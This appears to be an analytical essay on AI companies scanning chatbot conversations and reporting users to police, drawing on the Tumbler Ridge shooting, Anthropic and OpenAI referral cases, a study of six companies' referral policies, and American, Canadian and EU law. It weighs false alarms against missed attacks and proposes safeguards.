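Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that openness about such decisions is a better response to the case than pressing companies to report more users. But a company could report more users and also publish how it chooses them.

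### Would one call have prevented the attack?

British Columbia's lawsuit asserts, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That is easier to defend than a claim that a call would have prevented it, because the police would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later.

The police already knew about her. Mother Jones reports that officers went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they confiscated guns from the home and later returned them. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalisation, and she engaged heavily with violent and extremist material online. These interventions did not prevent the attack, so one more report might not have either.

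Yet that history is also the best argument for calling the police. OpenAI had the conversations but probably knew nothing of the fire, the guns or the hospital, while the police had a file but had not seen the conversations. Violent writing from someone with that background is much more worrying than the same writing from someone with no known history. The police could have considered the conversations and the file together before deciding whether to visit anyone.

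It is unclear what officers would have found at the house. The authorities said the guns that officers had confiscated and returned weren't the ones she used. If the guns she did use were already in the home in June 2025, officers might have removed them. If those guns were brought in later, a visit in June could have helped only if it led to treatment, continued supervision or a lasting restriction on guns in the home.

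Some invented figures show how quickly the chances shrink. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would follow up, a 40% chance that they would then find grounds to act, and a 40% chance that their action would still be effective in February. The chance of preventing the attack would be:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 13%

OpenAI didn't know which of its flagged users would kill. If it had, a 13% chance of saving eight lives would easily have justified a phone call, because it would save about one life on average. But if one in 1,000 similar accounts belonged to a future attacker, the company would have to report all 1,000 to save that one life on average, and the police would follow up on about 800 people, nearly all of them harmless. Some people would still favour reporting them all, and the police might need only a few minutes to set aside someone with no history and no access to weapons.

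Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often failed to respond properly to reports. Referrals can therefore harm innocent people and still fail to stop guilty ones. German still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage violence.

### Where the process failed

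| Step | What happened | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Software scans the first account | It flagged the account in June 2025 | OpenAI confirms it |
| Staff review the conversations | They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the user | OpenAI confirms it |
| Company decides on a referral | It didn't tell the police | Confirmed, but who decided and why is in dispute |
| Company looks for returning users | It didn't find the second account until after the attack | OpenAI confirms it |
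| Software scans the second account | Unknown | OpenAI declined to answer Follman |
| Police and health services respond to earlier incidents | Officers visited the home and at one point took guns, which they later returned | Press reports |

The software detected the conversations on the user's first account and sent them to people for review, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped in June 2025. The known failures came later, when OpenAI decided not to call the police and when it didn't notice that the user had returned with a second account. Detection may also have failed on that second account.

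The decision to ban her without a referral made her return more dangerous. A banned user can open another account or switch to a rival chatbot, and the company loses track of someone it considered worrying. An experienced threat assessor said people often get around bans and carry on. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk.

In the letter, O'Leary promised changes at each of these points. OpenAI would strengthen its referral criteria, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and improve its detection of returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses for violence. Reassessing them is sensible, but nothing known about the first account suggests that the threshold was the problem.

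### Other attackers who used ChatGPT

Less is known about whether the software raised a flag in other attacks involving ChatGPT. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. OpenAI said that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to be his and shared it with the police. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents cited by CNN. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI hasn't commented publicly on that case.

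In these cases, the software may have missed the conversations, or staff may have dismissed its flags. Better software would help with the first problem and more careful review with the second. An outsider who knows only that an attacker used ChatGPT can't tell which of these a company needs.

Some conversations may receive little or no scanning. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep the companies' data private. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI-industry source told Mother Jones that they are often a "total blind spot". This gap could be serious. A threat-assessment specialist described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots and said that most were about possible violence at work.

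### Three users reported to the police

In August 2026, police arrested a Florida man after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT messages to the FBI. He had repeatedly described plans to kill his former girlfriend and threatened her family, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*. That page is an AI-generated summary, so it deserves some caution. It says OpenAI's report prevented physical harm, but it mentions no charge, no evidence that he had prepared an attack and no outcome in court. OpenAI's October announcement also cited a Florida case, possibly this one, as an example of a disrupted plot.

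Anthropic reported the other two users. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police that the man intended to kill its employees, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on The San Francisco Standard. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September, the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

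He had written the message on a Friday, and Anthropic contacted the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. A spokesperson said the safeguards process was "working as intended". But more than three and a half days is a long time if someone who says he has a rifle is serious. The software may have flagged the message within seconds and the review caused the delay, or the software may have flagged it late. The published times don't show which happened.

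Anthropic was also in an unusual position in this case because its own staff were the possible victims. It could warn its security guards as well as the police, and it had strong reasons to be cautious. Days later, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Brinsa doesn't suggest that he was the same person.

About six weeks after the San Francisco messages, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she told investigators that she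 used Claude like a diary.

| User | Charge | Evidence of preparation | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida man, ChatGPT | Not given in the OECD summary | Detailed plans in his messages, but no physical preparation reported there | Arrested |
| San Francisco man, Claude | None by 4 September | His own claim to have bought a rifle | Banned, and says he was joking |
| Florida woman, Claude | Written threat of violence | Her own claim to have a new gun | Arrested and charged |

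In all three cases, the reported evidence is mainly what the users wrote. That includes any claim to own a gun, until police check it. If the claim is true, the threat becomes much more credible. Wilkins does not mention deputies finding a weapon.

An arrest doesn't show whether the company judged the person correctly. The Florida woman's charge concerns the threat, so even a conviction wouldn't show that she had planned to attack anyone. If she was only venting to what she thought of as a diary, the software correctly recognised threatening text, but a prediction that she would attack was wrong. The same applies to the man in San Francisco, who wasn't arrested, if he was joking.

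### An arrest over a joke

A clearer mistake involved a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose case Lurye's Associated Press investigation also covered. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. She wrote it in a chat on her school account, where Gaggle's software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a jail cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

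The flag is understandable because her sentence mentioned killing, a group of people and a day of the week. A language model given only that sentence might well flag it too, but the earlier messages showed that she was responding to teasing. Adults who had those messages, or could have asked for them, caused the damage by treating the joke as a crime anyway.

Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that he wished the school had used the incident to teach her something instead of involving the police. But once Gaggle sends an alert, the school and the police decide what happens, and Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence pushes schools towards reporting. The adults in Tennessee had little room for discretion, or used little of it, and a child was jailed, whereas OpenAI had discretion in the Tumbler Ridge case and chose not to report a dangerous user's conversations to the police.

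### Why mistaken alarms rarely become public

The San Francisco report is the nearest equivalent among these chatbot cases, but only if the man is telling the truth. Other users may have lost accounts or had police visit them over misunderstandings that were never publicly reported.

A user whose account is closed by mistake will find it much easier to open another one than to complain in public. To make a convincing case, he would probably have to show people the conversation, which might be a violent story, a sexual fantasy or something he wrote during a personal crisis. Even if he is innocent, a search for his name could then bring up the words "threat" and "police" for years.

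A police visit that ends without an arrest can leave little public record. Officers may not tell the person where the report came from. The company has little incentive to publicise its mistake, and it usually can't discuss a named user without revealing private information. The San Francisco case became public because a newspaper obtained the police report and the man agreed to talk to its reporter.

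Some mistaken alarms may also look like successes. If a company reports a user's threat and the police make an arrest, newspapers will probably describe a foiled attack. A later dismissal or acquittal usually gets less coverage, and even a person who pleads guilty to making the threat may never have meant it.

### Which cases become news

Most of these cases become public because of an attack or an arrest. News reports don't cover users whom reviewers correctly judged harmless, or users who abandoned a plan after talking to a relative, so error rates estimated from press reports will be badly wrong.

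Suppose a company reports 1,000 users to the police, and five of them would carry out an attack if nobody intervened. The police prevent two of those attacks simply by visiting, and the other three go ahead. Officers also arrest 20 harmless people for their threats. Newspapers cover the 20 arrests and the three attacks. Of those 23 cases, 13% end in an attack, compared with 0.3% of all the users the company reported.

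The two prevented attacks are among the 977 cases that nobody wrote about, and even the officers who made the visits may not know which two they were. Each of the three attacks, however, will lead people to ask why nobody did more. These attacks push companies to report more users, while the people reported by mistake mostly stay silent.

A company could learn more by comparing users who fell just short of its referral threshold with those who just exceeded it, since the two groups should be similar in most respects apart from the police report. If fewer of the reported users later became violent, the reports probably helped. But because attacks are so rare, the company would need about 16,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 0.5% and 0.3%, the rates in the example. At OpenAI's pace of about 200 referrals a quarter, it would take 20 years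 to report that many people.

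## What a wrongly flagged user faces, and what companies disclose

The man in the earlier example, who lost his job and wrote that he was going to kill his manager, had no plan to do it. Suppose he also told the chatbot that he knew where the manager parked. The consequences of a false alarm could range from a small loss of privacy to a criminal record, and he may never find out which messages triggered it.

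When the software wrongly flags a man's conversation, a reviewer may read all of it, including anything else he wrote that evening, such as details of his drinking or his wife's illness. His wife loses some privacy too, even if she has never used a chatbot. OpenAI does not promise to tell users about this kind of review, so if the reviewer dismisses the flag, the man will probably never know that a stranger read the chat and can't complain about it.

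If the reviewer decides that the user broke the rules, the company may close his account. OpenAI lets users appeal, but the appeal might fail because a threat breaks the rules whether or not he meant it. If he wins, he gets his account back, but the company can't take back a report it has already made to the police.

A police visit may end after a short conversation on the doorstep, but some go badly. Al-Sibai writes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that police killed a man in 2025 during a mental-health crisis involving a chatbot. The article also warns of swatting, in which someone makes a false report to send armed police to another person's home. A swatter could pose as the victim and type threats into a chatbot, which would send police to someone who had written nothing.

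Finally, prosecutors may charge the man over the words themselves. He can then defend himself in court, which takes time and money even if he wins.

None of the six large American AI companies promises to tell a wrongly flagged user that it reported him, even after the situation has calmed down. Five of them do promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. A user is therefore more likely to learn of a police request than of a report the company made on its own initiative.

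### What six companies' policies contain

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* They asked when a company may justifiably report a private chat without a government request, and whether companies publish their conditions for doing so.

They start from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first gave the information. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Chatbots are too new to have settled norms, so the researchers compared them with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages such as email. They then drew up eight criteria:

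| Criterion | Strength |
|---|---|
| 1. The danger is to life or physical safety, and serious | Required |
| 2. The harm is imminent | Presumptive |
| 3. The target is identifiable, whether a person, place or group | Presumptive |
| 4. A person reviews the case, relies on facts in the conversation, and applies factors the company has published | Required |
| 5. Only risks to others go to the police, while self-harm goes to crisis services | Recommended |
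| 6. The company discloses what kinds of information it hands over, and hands over only what is necessary | Required |
| 7. The state separately controls the use of the chat to punish the user | Recommended |
| 8. Users can read the criteria and procedure in advance, and learn of a referral after the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It may set aside a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception it has published beforehand. Meeting a recommended criterion gives users extra protection.

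The ratings rest largely on three sets of American rules for breaking confidentiality: the federal medical privacy rules known as HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require that the harm be serious and, in some form, imminent. The researchers always require serious harm. They normally require imminence too, but allow exceptions because a strict rule would miss someone who describes buying a gun for an attack without giving a date. They acknowledge that this is their own value judgment.

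In October 2026 the researchers collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and similar documents, and analysed 27 of them. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on the first six criteria and on both halves of the eighth, for a total of 48 judgments. They left out the seventh criterion because it concerns the state.

| Company | Refers only dangers to life or safety | Refers only imminent harm | States that a person reviews cases before referral | Limits how much it hands over | Promises to tell the user afterwards |
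|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No, but names emergencies | No | "Limited information" | No |
| Meta | No | No, but names emergencies | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the companies requires an identifiable target or discloses which facts decide a referral. Users can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" whether naming a street or owning a knife would be enough. Anthropic reserves the right to report users "at our sole discretion". The relevant Google and xAI clauses refer only to disclosing or sharing information and don't name the police as recipients.

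In August 2025, OpenAI said it would not send self-harm cases to the police. The other five companies' documents do not rule this out.

The three raters agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments (85%) and split two to one on the other seven, where the majority decided. The percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement, as kappa is, and some of the judgments were easy. For instance, no company mentions notice after a referral, so the raters had little room to disagree about it. They agreed less often on how much information companies hand over, with all three giving the same rating for only three of the six companies.

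The choice of which document to follow affected the results more than these disagreements did. OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 limits referrals to imminent violence against others, but the privacy policy it updated in September still allows sharing with governments to protect OpenAI's rights and property. At first, all three raters relied on the broader privacy policy and agreed that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. The researchers then adopted a rule that gives priority to the more specific document, and all three raters agreed that OpenAI had narrowed them. The raters applied each rule consistently, but their agreement doesn't show which rule is right. OpenAI could resolve this by stating which document takes priority.

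The study covers what companies publish, and their practice can be better or worse than their policies. For example, Anthropic's documents don't state that a person reviews a case before a referral, but its staff read the Florida woman's messages before the company reported her. A policy also can't show how often a company's reports are wrong.

### What American law permits

In the United States, the main law on handing over stored messages is the Stored Communications Act. It generally requires providers to keep the contents confidential, and the police mostly need a warrant to get them. But a provider may give the contents to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception doesn't require the provider to report, unlike the law on child sexual abuse material.

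Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies to chatbots at all, since chatbot users aren't writing to another person. If it does, a company that reports people earlier may have a legal problem, because a plan with no date, for an attack that may be months away, is hard to describe as an emergency that requires disclosure without delay. The company might then have to rely on another of the Act's exceptions, for example by arguing that users consented to such reports when they accepted its terms.

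In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California law now ties this duty to a serious threat that the patient has communicated to the therapist against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Cheon and colleagues, the legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of the same kind, decided case by case.

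The comparison is limited because a therapist has met the patient, usually knows some of the history and can ask what he meant, while a company has only the text, though it may have months of it. The condition about victims would also restrict the duty considerably. It would cover a man who threatens his former girlfriend by name, but perhaps not one who talks about shooting people at a school he doesn't identify.

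It is also unclear whether typing a threat to a chatbot counts as threatening anyone in the legal sense. Cheon and colleagues point out that some criminal laws require that the writer communicated the threat to another person, or that another person could view it. The Florida woman, charged with making a written threat, said she used Claude like a diary, and writing in a diary doesn't normally threaten anyone. A prosecutor could answer that the company's staff were able to read her messages and did. If courts accept that answer, the more clearly a company warns users that its staff may read their chats, the easier it will be to argue that a user knew another person could see the threat.

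### Duties to report in Canada and elsewhere

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia asked for a law requiring AI companies to report violent content to the police. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, doesn't include this requirement. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, complained about the omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

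The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would instead require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. A wrongly flagged user would then face an interruption and an unwanted suggestion to seek help, which is far milder than a police visit.

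The law firm Osler, in its summary *Bill C-34 at a glance*, interprets the bill as imposing no general duty to search for harmful content. But a chatbot must detect a violent intention before it can interrupt the user who expresses it, so the bill's interruption rule would in practice require some form of scanning.

Companies would also have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. The public would still learn more than it can from OpenAI's total of about 200 referrals in a quarter.

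The bill would do little for a wrongly flagged user. Its chapter on chatbots requires each company to provide a contact person for concerns, but gives users no right to appeal against a ban. For social media, though not for chatbots, the bill would forbid companies to mention a police report when they tell a user about action taken on a post. The clause makes no exception for cases where the danger has passed, whereas Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user at that point.

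Regulations could still add a reporting duty later. The bill would require companies to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express a violent intention, wording that seems broad enough to include calling the police. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

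American states have concentrated on other problems. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 state laws on companion chatbots, of which three are already in force and nine take effect in 2027. The laws share rules on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional. They don't share rules on reports to the police, although an individual law could still require them. New York's law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

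Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of something that raises the suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This covers a private chat only if the chatbot legally counts as a hosting service. Cheon and colleagues found no document in which a company states that its referral criteria differ by country.

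### Whether users accept reporting or hold back

There is little evidence on how users feel about companies reporting them to the police. After OpenAI disclosed its practice in August 2025, Al-Sibai collected angry reactions from lawyers, writers and others. A public defender worried about colleagues who use AI to work on criminal cases, since their questions are often about crimes. But people who post about a news story aren't a representative sample of users.

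According to Cheon and colleagues, a 2025 study by Tran and others found that whether chatbot users accept disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral falls short on both, because the user hasn't agreed to that particular report and the police need to know who the user is.

Research on government surveillance gives some reason to expect that people will hold back if they know their chatbot conversations are scanned. Cheon and colleagues cite studies showing that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects and made fewer searches they thought might interest the authorities. In a survey, most respondents said they would be more careful about their searches if they knew the government was monitoring them.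 These studies concern searching and reading, and someone who wants to talk about their anger may behave differently, particularly if they have nobody else to tell.

The closest evidence from health care is about suicide. Fear of coercive treatment can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Saltz and Leibowicz report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) that some people avoid helplines because a call might end with an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Someone with violent thoughts might avoid a chatbot for the same reason, and so miss a chance to be calmed down or directed to help.

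None of this research measures whether a chatbot company's referral policy changes what its users write. Cheon and colleagues suggest surveys, but an experiment would be better. A company could show a random half of its users a clear notice about police referrals, then compare how often the two groups discussed anger, violence or mental health over the following months. If the group shown the notice discussed these topics less, the result would still be ambiguous, because innocent people could have stopped asking for help or dangerous people could have learned to keep quiet.

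### How much evidence should justify a police report?

Supporters of a lower threshold argue that people who plan attacks seldom tell a chatbot their target, date and method, so staff who wait for all three will report some attackers too late and others never. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a consistent national threshold at which companies must report people who plot or threaten violence, according to radio station 620 CKRM.

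In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab makes the opposite case, arguing that people constantly write violent things to chatbots while drafting crime novels, playing games or letting off steam. Threat assessors find their task difficult even when they know a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and a company usually has almost none of that information. Research on suicide supports his doubts about prediction. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every 100 people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years.

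The best answer to Diab is that the police can check a report against their own records, so it needn't be a prediction. Similarly, Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a national agency, which decides what to forward to the police. Diab replies that chats are harder to interpret than cases that must already be reported by law, such as suspected child abuse, and that a legal duty would push companies to report too much.

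His concern about incentives is well founded, as some invented figures show. Suppose that failing to report a real attacker would cost a company $10 million in fines and damages, while a mistaken report costs it $1,000 in staff time. By the formula used earlier for deciding when to act, it would pay the company to report anyone with more than this chance of being an attacker:

1,000 / (10,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01%

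The company's threshold for reporting is therefore one in 10,000. Most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the user and the police, so the company leaves it out of the calculation. If the law also made the company pay $100,000 for each careless report, the threshold would rise to about one in 100. A duty to report that penalizes only failures to report would therefore produce a very low threshold, however legislators worded it.

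Diab considers a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body staffed by trained threat assessors. He accepts that this could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable, but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and that the assessors would still be working from fragments of information. The first objection is weaker where companies already scan conversations, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because the remaining question is whether company staff or public officials should judge what the software finds. The second is harder to answer. Assessors would need police or medical records to assess a user fully, and few people would want them to look up the medical history of everyone the software flags, including novelists.

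He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and health professionals. A witness before the Canadian committee, quoted by MediaPolicy.ca, took the opposite view, saying that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed."

Cheon and colleagues try to find a middle position. As a rule, a company would report only imminent threats to an identifiable target. It could make an exception if the conversation showed concrete preparations and a person had confirmed both an intention to attack and a realistic ability to do it. They apply this to four cases:

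- Someone who pours out anger and writes "I want to kill them", with no means or preparation, stays out of police hands. The company might suggest counselling.
- Someone who writes that he will attack a particular person tonight with a knife he owns goes to the police.
- Someone who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date or place may go to the police under the exception.
- For someone who writes that he will harm his family and then himself, the police get only the part about the family, if it meets the criteria. The company handles the suicide risk through crisis support.

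The man who lost his job falls between the first two cases. He has named a target and knows where to find him, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon or a time. A reviewer who followed the criteria would probably not report him.

The criteria would still cover some harmless users and miss some dangerous ones. The San Francisco user who wrote that he had a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target might well have met the criteria, yet he says he was joking. And if the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account contained only long violent scenarios, with no sign of real preparations, the exception would not have covered her. Supporters of a lower threshold can fairly object that her case started the debate. Cheon and colleagues propose warnings, account restrictions and offers of counselling for worrying conversations that don't meet the criteria, but they acknowledge that a ban didn't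 stop the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

### Safeguards and the errors they reduce

Some safeguards, unlike a change of threshold, can reduce one kind of error without necessarily increasing the other, or at least limit the harm from mistakes.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Fewer arbitrary reports, and fewer omissions that nobody can question | People may learn what not to write |
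| Human review before a referral | Fewer mistaken reports | Reviewers also dismiss some real threats |
| Minimal disclosure | Less harm from each mistaken report | The police may lack context |
| Notice to the user afterwards | Users can point out mistakes | It could alert a dangerous person if it comes too early |
| Separate court review before punishment | Fewer convictions for words alone | Slower prosecutions |
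| Outside audit | Can find both mistaken reports and missed threats | More strangers read private chats |

Companies can publish their referral criteria without helping attackers much. Cheon and colleagues want them to disclose which facts lead to a referral, such as a target, a weapon or a date, but not how the software detects those facts. Some attackers will still avoid mentioning a weapon, but users can also find the limits by trial and error without published criteria, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly did.

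Minimal disclosure could harm an innocent user. Cheon and colleagues suggest sending relevant excerpts and letting the police obtain further information through legal process. But the sentence that looks most threatening often most needs context, as with the Tennessee girl's joke. A fair excerpt would have to include whatever suggests that the threat isn't serious, even if that means handing over more of the conversation.

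Notifying users after a referral would help the company as well as the users. A user could explain that the conversation was a scene from a novel and send the manuscript, evidence the company couldn't get otherwise. Some users would lie, so the company would have to check what they sent. Cheon and colleagues would let the company delay or omit the notice if it might increase the danger or obstruct an investigation, as long as the company recorded its reasons.

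The proposed court review would come later still. It is modeled on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients in criminal proceedings. Before prosecutors could punish a user for the conversation itself, a judge would consider whether the referral had been justified and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. Prosecutors could still use the chat in the ordinary way as evidence of another crime. The review would come too late to prevent a police visit to the man who lost his job, but it might keep him from being convicted for what he wrote one angry evening.

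Under Canada's bill, accredited researchers could request data from chatbot companies, but not users' conversations or the circumstances in which a company notified the police. They could study how many reports a company makes, but not whether it reported the right people or overlooked others.
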